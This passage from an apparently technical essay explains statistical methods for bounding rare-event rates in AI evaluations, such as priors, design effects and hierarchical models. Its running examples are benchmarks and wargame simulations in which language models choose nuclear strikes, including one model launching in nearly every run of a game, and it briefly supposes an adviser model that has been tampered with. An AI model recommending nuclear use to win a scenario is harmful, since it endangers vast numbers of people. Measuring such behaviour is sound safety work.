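Winkler and colleagues have a second argument, to which neither objection applies. An upper bound is cautious only when underestimating the rate would do more harm than overestimating it. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate into Bayes' theorem gives a chance of less than 2% that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean instead, with a prior based on expert advice, gives 5.3%, so the supposedly conservative bound makes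 the disorder look less likely.

The same thing could happen with a nuclear adviser. Suppose a model that has given 29,580 answers without recommending a strike suddenly recommends one, and an official wonders whether someone has tampered with it. Assume the chance of tampering was 1 in 100,000 before that answer, and that a tampered model would always recommend a strike. If the official uses the 95% bound of one in 9,900 as the model's ordinary rate, the chance of tampering rises to about 9%. If the official uses the uniform prior's mean of one in 29,582, it rises to 23%. The first figure is lower because a higher ordinary rate makes it more likely that an untampered model would recommend a strike.

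Two replies, from Browne and Eddings, appeared in *Letters to the Editor*. Browne argued that few people know the exact formula, and offered the improved rule of three to investigators who refuse to use a prior. Winkler and colleagues answered that investigators have a greater obligation to think about the prior when they have fewer data. They also noted that Browne had misprinted the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05.

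Eddings suggested reporting the likelihood, which is the probability of the data at each possible rate, and leaving the priors to readers. A support interval contains every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the highest. For n clean runs, it extends from 0 to 1 − k^(−1/n). The usual choices of k are 8 and 32, which give upper ends of 6.7% and 10.9% for 30 runs. Setting k = 20 gives the exact 95% bound. Eddings agreed that decisions require a realistic prior. Winkler answered that somebody usually has to decide, and that many readers cannot do the updating themselves. Researchers should therefore publish the likelihood, commit to a prior and show what other reasonable priors would change.

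### The case for the uniform prior

Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior. They argue that it agrees with the rule of three, as few other common noninformative priors do, so people who distrust Bayesian methods and people who use them can accept nearly the same bound. They also argue that it makes every count from 0 to 30 launches equally likely before a 30-run test, which is a natural way to express having no idea what will happen.

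If all 31 possible launch counts were equally likely, three or four of Touchent's 108 cells would have no launches, and another three or four would have a launch in every run. The actual numbers are 14 and 45. The Jeffreys prior comes closer, with about 11 of each, but the comparison is rough because the 108 cells come from only nine models. A hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from all the cells at once, would make better use of this pattern.

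The uniform prior also extends easily to questions with several options. Tuyl (2017) shows in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* that a prior other statisticians had proposed for general use is inadequate when some options have counts of zero, and he sees no reason to abandon the uniform prior. With the benchmark's five options, a uniform prior over all possible sets of shares gives each option a Beta(1, 4) prior. Because a is still 1, the 95% bound after 30 clean runs is 8.4%, close to the 9.2% for two options.

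For a safety claim, the uniform prior is the better default of the two. Its bound almost matches the one that has a 95% guarantee, while the Jeffreys bound of 6.2% depends on the added assumption that very low rates are common. The uniform prior's mean of 3.1% is less useful because it reflects the length of the test more than anything about the model. After n clean runs, the mean is 1/(n + 2) whatever the event is.

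Some decisions call for a single best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson recommend 2/(5n) when n trials produce no events and the observed share otherwise. The formula approximates an estimate that Quigley and Revie derived by minimizing the largest expected error. For 30 clean runs it gives 1.3%, about what a beta prior with a = 0.4 would give. They want to make treatments easier to compare, because the rule of three gives a worst case for a treatment with no events, while the observed share gives a central estimate for a treatment with some.

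However, the estimate cannot show that the treatments differ. In one example from Quigley and colleagues, an audit finds that 1% of sepsis deaths were preventable, and a hospital with new procedures then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they treat as a reduction in risk. But if the risk were still 1%, the hospital would have a 61% chance of seeing no such deaths. Any series of more than 40 patients with no preventable deaths would produce an estimate below 1%, whether or not the procedures had helped.

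### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Engineers who assess safety software have another method for people who can't specify a whole prior. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask an expert for one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%." They then search all the priors that fit the statement for the one that makes the software look worst. The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s partly motivated their work. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the regulators eventually accepted a safety case that required only one in 1,000.

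Suppose the expert is 1 − x sure that the rate is at most y. Before any runs, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x at exactly y and the remaining x at a rate of 1. The chance of failure on the next run is then

x + y − xy,

or 10.9% for the 90% statement above. The doubt, x, dominates. To claim one in 1,000 on belief alone, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure of a rate below one in 10,000.

A single clean run rules out a rate of 1, so the worst prior moves the doubtful part to some lower rate, z. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is z has become

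w = x(1 − z)^n / [x(1 − z)^n + (1 − x)(1 − y)^n].

The chance of a nuclear choice on the next run is y + w(z − y), where w is the probability, given the clean runs, that the rate is z rather than y. The assessor chooses the z that makes this chance largest. Suppose there are 30 clean runs and the assessor began with a 10% doubt (x) that the rate is below 1% (y). The worst z is then about 4.3%, which is high enough to raise the estimate but low enough to have a fair chance of producing 30 clean runs. The worst-case chance of a nuclear choice on the next run falls from 10.9% before the runs to 1.13% after them. This is lower than the 3.1% given by the uniform prior, even though it is a worst case, because the assessor was already 90% sure that the rate was below 1%.

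This figure never drops below y, however long the clean record, because the worst prior gives no probability to rates below y. Bishop and colleagues find that experts can get below this limit if they give some probability to the software having no faults. In one example, an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. After 1,000 clean demands (occasions on which the software had to act), the worst case is 0.0504%. If the expert was also 90% sure beforehand that the software was fault-free, the worst case is 0.0032%. Bishop and colleagues think an engineer could defend such a belief for a simple, formally checked program. It would be much harder to defend for a language model.

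The worst prior also depends on the question. If the tester wants the probability that the rate is at most 1%, instead of the chance of a nuclear choice on the next run, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1% and 10% just above it. Clean runs cannot separate two rates that are almost equal, so the probability that the rate is at most 1% stays at 90% whether there are 30 runs or 30 million.

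A test may need to be much longer if the assessor specifies only part of a prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those three probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure. Moving the upper cutoff to one in 50,000 lowers the requirement to about 39,000. Most of the reassurance from 4,602 demands without a failure therefore comes from the uniform prior's exact shape within those ranges, which few people could justify.

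These calculations treat runs as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows each result to depend on the ones before it. Under that assumption, an assessor who always takes the worst case can become less confident as clean runs accumulate, if the other evidence about the software is weak.

### Predicting the next runs

People who rely on a model usually care about what it will do next, more than about its rate. Under a uniform prior, the chance that m further runs are all clean after n clean ones is

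(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

A test of 299 clean runs certifies a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one nuclear choice in the next 299 runs is then 299/599, or about 50%. For a general beta prior and a long test, the chance that the next m runs are all clean is roughly

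((b + n)/(b + n + m))^a.

When the second batch is as long as the first and b is small, the chance that the second batch contains no nuclear choices is about (1/2)^a. Under the Jeffreys prior, a is 1/2, so the chance of at least one is about 29%.

A ministry can use the same formulas to plan a test. To keep the chance of any nuclear choice during a model's time in service below 1%, it needs about 99 clean test runs for each expected use under the uniform prior and 49 under the Jeffreys prior. The approach based on a 95% confidence bound took about 300, because it keeps the chance below 1% even if the rate is at the upper bound, while the predictive formulas average over all the rates the prior allows.

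| Prior | Clean runs needed for a 95% chance that the rate is below 1% | Chance of a nuclear choice in the next 299 runs after 299 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 298 | 50% |
| Benchmark rates, Beta(1.5, 196) | 193 | 51% |
| Jeffreys | 191 | 29% |
| Touchent's launch rates, Beta(0.25, 0.09) | 121 | 16% |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion | 33 | 5% |
| Half "never", half uniform | 16 | 0.2% |

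The uniform and benchmark priors give almost the same prediction, even though one needs 105 more runs than the other to reach 95%. The benchmark prior makes rates above 1% unlikely, but it also gives little weight to rates very close to zero. A tester who compares priors only by their predictions, or only by the number of runs they need, could miss a large disagreement.

### Reporting sensitivity to the prior

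A tester should first publish the number of nuclear choices and the number of runs, since readers can combine them with any prior. The tester should then state their own prior, written down before the runs, and the evidence behind it. If that evidence comes from other models or other scenarios, the report should explain why they are a fair guide. It should also give the probability of the claim before and after the test, so that readers can see how much of the confidence came from the runs.

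The comparison should include priors with different values of a. Varying only b, or trying several priors with the same mean, can hide how much the conclusion depends on the prior. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are a reasonable minimum, and anyone who uses a more optimistic prior should also report the result under the uniform prior.

Another approach is to work backwards from the decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes that an analyst ask whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible, instead of extracting a full prior from an expert. Suppose an agency will approve a model only if there is at least a 90% chance that its rate is below 1%. Under a Beta(a, 1) prior, the chance of a rate below r before the test is r^a. Thirty runs without a nuclear choice meet the agency's standard only if a is about 0.11 or less. At a =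 0.11, the chance before the test that the rate was below 1% is 0.01^0.11, or about 60%. The analyst can therefore ask the expert, "Were you at least 60% sure, before the test, that the rate was below 1%?" Most people will find that easier to answer than a question about a.

The 60% figure applies only to priors of that shape. The prior that gives half its weight to a rate of exactly zero puts the probability of a rate below 1% at 50.5% before the runs and still reaches 98% after them, so the analyst has to ask the expert separately whether a rate of exactly zero is possible. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published result might read: "The model launched in 0 of 30 runs, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 9.5% on its launch rate. The probability that the rate is below 1% is 27% under a uniform prior and 56% under the Jeffreys prior. It reaches 90% only for readers who already thought such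 a low rate likely or who give substantial weight to the model never launching."

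## When runs share a scenario and are not independent

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 29,580 responses to 5,916 prompts, which came from only 76 scenarios. The right number of trials depends on which rate the reader wants to bound. A record with no nuclear choice supports three very different bounds, depending on whether the trials are responses, prompts or scenarios.

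| Rate to bound | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tested prompts | 29,580 responses | 0.01% |
| Average over new scenarios of the same kind, worst case | 76 scenarios | 3.9% |
| Any single tested prompt | 5 runs | 45% |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, makes the distinction between the first two rows for tests with right answers. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations.

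### The tested prompts

For a fixed list of prompts, independence is a reasonable assumption. Each run was a separate request, and the model kept no memory of earlier ones. The prompts surely differ in their rates, but this cannot make the bound too low. Let p₁ to pₙ be the rates behind the n responses and p̄ their average. The chance of no nuclear choice is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average, so

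[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]^(1/n) ≤ 1 − p̄.

Raising both sides to the nth power gives

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n.

If the average rate were above 0.0101%, the right-hand side would be below 5%, and so would the true chance of Claude's record. The bound from the simple binomial model therefore holds for the average rate, however much the rate varies between prompts.

This average gives every prompt the same weight, whereas Jensen and colleagues give every scenario the same weight. Their weighting makes scenarios with few prompts count for more, which raises the bound. A scenario that names only the acting state, with all nine nuclear powers in that role, would have 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 responses. If no scenario has fewer, then in the worst case all of Claude's hidden nuclear choices are in one such scenario, and the bound on the equally weighted average is about 0.03%.

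The 45% bound for a single prompt is 1 − 0.05^(1/5). It holds for all 5,916 prompts at once, with no correction for their number, provided the tester planned to report it only if every run was clean. If one prompt had a rate above 45%, its five runs would include a nuclear choice more than 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, at most five prompts can have a rate of 10% or more, because six such prompts would have at most a 0.9^30, or 4.2%, chance of 30 clean runs. A low average rate is therefore compatible with a few dangerous prompts, and they can't be identified from the record.

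### New scenarios of the same kind

Suppose the 76 scenarios are a random sample of those the benchmark's experts might have written, and let μ be the chance that Claude chooses nuclear use in one response to a new scenario. If we draw one response at random from each tested scenario, those 76 responses are independent, so the chance that none includes nuclear use is (1 − μ)^76. The chance that none of the 29,580 responses includes it can't be higher. The 95% upper bound on μ is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/76), or 3.9%, however similar the responses to each scenario are.

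In the worst case, Claude either always or never chooses nuclear use in a given scenario. The first response to each scenario would then show which, and the other 388 or so would add no information. The two experts did not draw their scenarios at random, so even the 3.9% bound depends on new scenarios resembling the old ones.

The nine acting states need no similar discount, because they are the only nuclear-armed states. But Claude's rate of nuclear threats ranges from 7.1% when it advises Israel to 16.2% when it advises Pakistan, so an official who cares about one state should compute a bound from that state's responses alone.

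### The design effect

The truth probably lies between 76 trials and 29,580. Survey statisticians describe the middle ground with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike two responses to the same scenario are. For nuclear choices it has a concrete meaning. If one response to a scenario is a nuclear choice, the chance that another response to the same scenario is one too is

μ + ρ(1 − μ).

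When μ is tiny, this probability is almost exactly ρ. If ρ is 0.1, then in a scenario where Claude has chosen nuclear use once, it would do so again about one time in ten.

Suppose each scenario has m responses, and each response has variance σ². If the responses are independent, their total has variance mσ². If every pair has correlation ρ, the m(m − 1) ordered pairs add m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum by mσ² gives the design effect,

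1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives an equivalent number of independent ones. In the benchmark, m averages about 389.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29,580 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 743 | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 195 | 152 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 389 | 76 | 3.9% |

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the bound fortyfold, because each response shares its scenario with 388 others.

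The design effect matches variances, and a variance does not determine the chance of seeing no events. The approximation is still good here, and it is conservative. For a given ρ and average rate, seeing no events is most likely when most scenarios have a rate of zero and the rest share a rate of about ρ. The exact bound in that case is 0.40% at ρ = 0.1 and 2.0% at ρ = 0.5, the same as in the table.

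When scenarios differ in size, giving every response the same weight can let a few large scenarios dominate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' memories, gives an example with no events in 141 trials from nine configurations. At ρ = 1, those trials are equivalent to 5.4 independent trials, well below the number of configurations. Weighting each scenario equally largely avoids this problem.

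### Borrowing a value for ρ

Claude's zeros carry no information about ρ. The usual estimate is

(B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W),

where B measures the variation between scenarios and W the variation within them. If every response is the same, both are zero and the formula gives 0/0. If Claude's true rate is close enough to zero, a clean record is almost certain whatever ρ is.

The memory study had the same problem and reported its bound at several values of ρ. Earlier drafts gave 2.65%, which assumes the 141 trials are independent. The bound rises to 8.8% at ρ = 0.1 and 41.7% at ρ = 1. (These are upper ends of two-sided Wilson intervals. The one-sided exact bounds would be about 2.1%, 7.2% and 42.6%.) Reporting several values makes the uncertainty clear, but a reader who has to make a decision also needs to know which value of ρ to use.

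Claude threatened nuclear force in 9.86% of responses. If its five runs of each prompt were independent at that rate, about 40% of prompts would have some responses with a nuclear threat and some without, but only 17% do. If threat rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, the 9.86% and 17% figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.54 between runs of the same prompt. Prompts from one scenario differ in acting state and wording, so the correlation across a whole scenario should be no higher. Taking 0.54 as a ceiling gives an upper bound of 2.1% on Claude's rate of nuclear use in new scenarios. Jensen and colleagues have published all their responses, so anyone can compute the correlation within a scenario directly.

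Correlations from other tests cover nearly the whole range. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.48 within tasks in a pilot, which would give Claude a bound of 1.9%. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, reports about 0.74 for arithmetic problems built from the same template, which would give a bound of 2.9%, and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project, which would give 0.16%.

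Qiu also tested whether ρ can be estimated from other models. For a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, Qiu estimated ρ and related quantities from 10 AI systems and used them to predict how much noisier the scores of 119 other systems would become if all the test tasks came from a few projects. When the tasks came from two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median result. Individual systems varied much more, with most values of ρ between 0.007 and 0.073. Other models can therefore suggest a typical ρ, but Claude's may differ from it. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on 72% of escalation prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Claude and 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The average over the eight models was 43%.

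Borrowing ρ from threats also assumes that ρ stays the same for a much rarer event. In many statistical models, the log-odds of each scenario, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead follow a bell curve around the language model's average. Suppose the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2, so that a scenario one standard deviation above the middle has about seven times the odds of a typical one. For an event with a rate of 10%, similar to the rate of Claude's threats, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29. Applying that ρ to nuclear use gives a bound of 1.1%, while applying the same standard deviation gives about 0.014%, because it corresponds to a ρ below 0.01 for very rare events.

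The two bounds differ by a factor of about 80, and we cannot tell from Claude's clean record which is right. Keeping ρ constant makes sense if Claude's nuclear choices would come from a few crises in which it often recommends a strike, while keeping the spread constant makes sense if the rates in all scenarios shrink in proportion. The best evidence would come from the six other models that chose nuclear use in 0.65% to 1.93% of responses, since their answers show how nuclear choices cluster when they are rare. Until someone measures that clustering, keeping ρ constant is the more cautious choice.

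### Error bars that collapse at zero

Because responses to the same scenario are correlated, Jensen and colleagues compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping scenarios. They draw 76 scenarios at random from the original 76, allowing repeats, and calculate the rate. They do this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method is sensible for nuclear threats, which occur in many scenarios. But Claude's rate of nuclear use is zero in every scenario, so every draw gives zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

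The method still fails when there is a single event. Suppose GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use exactly once, in a scenario of average size. About 37% of the draws would leave that scenario out, and hardly any would include it more than three times. The interval would therefore run from zero to three times the observed rate, which is about 0.01%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which treats all 29,580 responses as independent, ends at 0.019%, so the method meant to add caution gives the lower upper limit.

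Clustered standard errors fail in the same way. The method starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of answers from the same group, which is positive when the two answers deviate from the average in the same direction. If no answer deviates from the average, every term is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made the method standard advice for testing language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, makes clustered intervals easy to compute, so more testers may get a standard error of zero without noticing the problem.

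Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize such error bars for small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation.) They simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions, some of them in related groups. Intervals from ordinary standard errors, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap all contained the true rate too rarely.

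Bootstrapping whole groups also requires many groups. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time when 100 arithmetic problems came from 10 templates, and 53% of the time when 40 programming tasks came from two projects. With a single project, coverage was zero because every draw picks the same project again. Qiu got much better results by widening ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data. These intervals had 93% to 98% coverage for scores based on single attempts. Coverage fell to 76% in one test of whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, which is similar to asking whether a model makes at least one nuclear choice in a long crisis. Widening doesn't help when the count is zero either, because the ordinary interval then has zero width and multiplying it changes nothing. The tester has to apply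 the discount to the number of trials before computing an exact bound.

### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a model that builds the clustering in. Each scenario t has its own rate θₜ, which comes from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The number of nuclear choices in a scenario then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The parameter d controls how similar the scenarios are, and ρ equals 1/(d + 1). Bowyer and colleagues give θ a uniform prior and d an exponential prior with a mean of 1, then update both on the counts.

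Under this model, the 95% upper bound on θ is about 2% for 76 equal scenarios with 389 clean responses each. The bound is this high mainly because the prior for d makes ρ as likely to be above 0.59 as below it. Fixing ρ at 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.11%, compared with 0.40% from the design effect for the same ρ. The model's bound is smaller because a beta distribution spreads nuclear choices over more scenarios than the worst case does, which makes a clean record less likely.

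Updating on the data also raises the probability that ρ is above 0.9, from about 11% to 29%. This is a side effect of the uniform prior on θ, which gives high rates a lot of weight. More of those rates are compatible with a record with no nuclear choices when ρ is high. A tester should not report the rise as evidence of clustering.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of grouped questions that the beta-binomial model was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favored this model because the simulated data came from the same distributions it assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the bell-curve ones. For a count of zero, the model gives a usable interval, unlike the bootstrap, but the tester has to justify the prior for d as carefully as the prior for the rate.

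A hierarchical model can estimate the spread from several language models at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for this purpose. A simple version for the nuclear benchmark would be

log-odds of nuclear use = model effect + scenario effect,

with the scenario effects following a bell curve. The software would fit all eight models together. Estimates for scenarios with little data would move toward the average, by an amount that depends on how much the scenarios differ. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

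Scenario effects can't be estimated from Claude's record alone, but they could be estimated by fitting Claude jointly with six models that made a fair number of nuclear choices. The fit would also treat Claude's restraint as stronger evidence in scenarios where other models chose a strike than in scenarios where none did. It would assume that the same scenarios are dangerous for every model and that the spread in log-odds is constant, which is the assumption that produced the 0.014% bound above. The estimate of Claude's own effect would still depend on the prior, because with no nuclear choices the likelihood keeps rising as the effect goes toward minus infinity.

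More recent work supports hierarchical models for ordinary scores. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which builds on HiBayES, compared them with bootstrapping groups. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helps an agent changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. NIST fitted similar models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for performance on new questions, but had to make more assumptions. These comparisons used scores away from zero, where the data can correct a poor assumption much more than they can when no run contains a nuclear choice.

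### A pooled rate that describes no cell

Correlated runs can be misleading even when a few events occur. Touchent counts 5 launches in 180 Japanese runs (2.8%), but all 5 came from one of the six cells, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 5 of 30 runs.

If all 180 runs were independent draws at a single rate, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would be 0.9% to 6.4%. That interval contains neither the 16.7% rate in the one cell with launches nor the 0% rate in the others. The formula for ρ gives about 0.14 for these six cells, which makes the design effect 5. The 180 runs then count as 36 independent ones, and the five launches count as one. The interval for 1 of 36 is 0.07% to 14.5%, which reflects the uncertainty more realistically but is still for an average across the six cells, which nobody will use.

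An official will consult one model about one crisis, and widening the interval around the average of three models does not make that average the rate of any one of them. Testers should report the cells separately, as Touchent's full results do. Pooling makes sense for prompts that a user might plausibly draw at random, such as different wordings of the same crisis. Even then, a tester should report the highest rate in any group alongside the average.

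### More scenarios or more runs

Suppose a tester can afford a fixed number of runs and wants to bound the rate in new scenarios. If scenarios cost nothing, the best plan is one run in each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for averages in general. With T responses in total and M per prompt, the variance of the average is

(M × variance between prompts + variance within prompts) / T,

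which is lowest when M is 1. The same holds for scenarios and for the bound after a clean record.

| Scenarios | Responses per scenario | Total responses | Bound if ρ = 0.1 | Bound if ρ = 0.5 | Bound if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 39 | 2,964 | 0.48% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 76 | 389 | about 29,580 | 0.40% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1 | 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 760 | 39 | 29,640 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.39% |

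Collecting ten times as many responses to the same 76 scenarios barely lowers the bound, but spreading the original number of responses over ten times as many scenarios lowers it by a factor of eight to ten. One run in each of 299 scenarios is enough to establish a rate below 1% without assuming a value for ρ, whereas Claude's 29,580 responses are enough only if ρ is below about 0.25.

Scenarios do cost something. Each of the benchmark's had an expert author and several reviewers, while a run costs one short request. If a new scenario costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per scenario that gives the lowest variance for the money is

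√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a scenario costs as much as 10,000 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is 300 when ρ is 0.1 and 100 when ρ is 0.5. The benchmark's 389 runs per scenario are therefore not obviously wasteful. Running each prompt once instead of five times would save about 23,700 runs, enough to pay for two more scenarios at that price. A tester who wants a much lower bound needs a cheaper way to produce good scenarios, because cheaper runs will hardly help.

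Within a scenario, running new versions of the prompt usually gives more information than repeating an old one. With the correlation of 0.54 estimated from Claude's threats, five runs of one prompt give about as much information as 1.6 independent runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found similar priorities for MMLU, a general knowledge test. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72% of the variance in the estimated score, so the paper's planning method adds questions first and new wordings only when the questions run out.

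Repeats are useful when the list of prompts is fixed. Miller calculates that if questions range evenly from impossible to certain, a second answer to each cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of further answers can bring the total cut above two-thirds. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, make a stronger case for repeats. They estimate the average over a fixed set of tasks with several planned runs each. One run per task may give exactly the right average, but the tester cannot know this without checking whether a second run would agree. On a coding benchmark with 880 tasks, they ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, for a total of 1,100 runs. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing the 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

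If no run on a fixed list of prompts produces a nuclear choice, the bound on the average rate depends only on the total number of runs, provided that every prompt gets the same number. Repeating prompts matters more for bounding the rate on the worst prompt. After five runs without a nuclear choice, its rate could still be as high as 45%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs of the prompt. Doing this for all 5,916 prompts is impractical, but a tester can do it for a few that most closely resemble the intended use, or for those on which other models chose a strike.

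If a nuclear choice appears, the tester should run that prompt a few hundred more times. The original five runs are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 60%, and those rates call for different responses. The tester should count the extra runs separately, because adding them to the main count would give the most dangerous prompt more weight than planned.

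## Whether a bound holds outside the tested scenarios

An upper bound applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester sampled. All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results varied widely. It chose nuclear use in less than 0.01% of responses in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, but it launched in 355 of 360 runs in Touchent's simulations and crossed the tactical threshold in 9 of 14 player-games in Payne's. If it made two nuclear choices in the benchmark, its upper bound there would be about one in 4,700. Applying that bound to Touchent's scenarios would underestimate the launch rate by a factor of more than 4,000.

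Comparisons between models do not reliably hold across scenarios either. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use in 1.93% of benchmark responses, far more often than GPT-5.2. But in the English version of Touchent's dominant scenario, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs and Gemini in 16. Rankings also change between topics within the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

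### Why GPT-5.2's results differ so much

The three studies differ in many ways at once.

| | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent | Payne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend one of five courses of action | Choose the last move in a board game | Lead a country through a whole game |
| What counts as success | Not defined | Winning, which a launch guarantees | Winning, by knockout or on the final balance |
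| Nuclear retaliation | Depends on the scenario | Impossible | Possible |
| Countries | Real | Fictional | Fictional |
| What came before the decision | A short description | Nine scripted rounds that end with Alpha's weapons armed | Turns that the model played itself |
| GPT-5.2's result | Under 0.01% of responses | 355 of 360 runs | 9 of 14 player-games |

The studies also count different events. A model has many chances to make a nuclear choice in a player-game, but only one in a benchmark question. Touchent's prompt deliberately leaves out civilians, suffering and ethics, whereas Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the tournament, reports reminding the models how devastating all-out nuclear war would be.

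Some simple explanations fail. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of the dominant scenario, which Alpha wins anyway, so it did not launch only out of necessity. Competition alone was not enough, since GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six open-ended player-games. Fear of retaliation did not reliably stop it either, because it crossed the threshold in all eight games with a deadline, against opponents with nuclear weapons. A combination of causes could still explain the results. For example, the instruction to win might matter only when a launch is safe or time is short. The three studies differ in at least six ways, so they cannot show which combination is right. That would take experiments that change one condition at a time.

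### Changing one condition at a time

Touchent's main experiment changed only the language of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs of the dominant scenario in English and in none in Japanese. The same change cut its rate from 93% to 17% in the balanced scenario, but just from 97% to 90% in the desperate scenario, where only a launch can win. Switching from English can also raise the rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs of the dominant scenario in English and 13% in Japanese, but in 100% in French and Portuguese.

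A bound from tests in some languages may not hold in another. In the balanced scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 90 runs across English, Japanese and French, which gives an upper bound of 3.3%. In Portuguese, it launched in 9 of 30 runs. If its Portuguese rate had been 3.3%, the probability of nine or more launches would have been about 1 in 3 million. A tester who had covered only the other three languages might reasonably have expected Portuguese to be similar.

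A language model translated the prompts from English, so small differences in wording could explain part of the effect. To check this, Touchent added an instruction to do all internal analysis in a specified language. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in the dominant scenario, with 30 runs for each combination.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
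| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The two English prompts differ only in the language named in the instruction, so translation cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question.

The instruction itself also had an effect. Telling the model to reason in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%, even though the model was already reading English. Touchent suggests that a demand for explicit analysis pushes the model toward calculating the winning move. The instruction does not mention war, winning or morality, and a developer might add a similar one just so that staff can read the model's reasoning.

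Deadlines had an equally large effect in Payne's games, although the evidence is weaker. GPT-5.2's rate was 1 of 6 player-games (17%) without a deadline and 8 of 8 with one. If deadlines made no difference and the player-games were independent, a gap this large would have a probability of 0.003 by Fisher's exact test. Even the one-sided upper bound from the open-ended games, 58%, would have been too low for the deadline games, where the corresponding lower bound is 69%.

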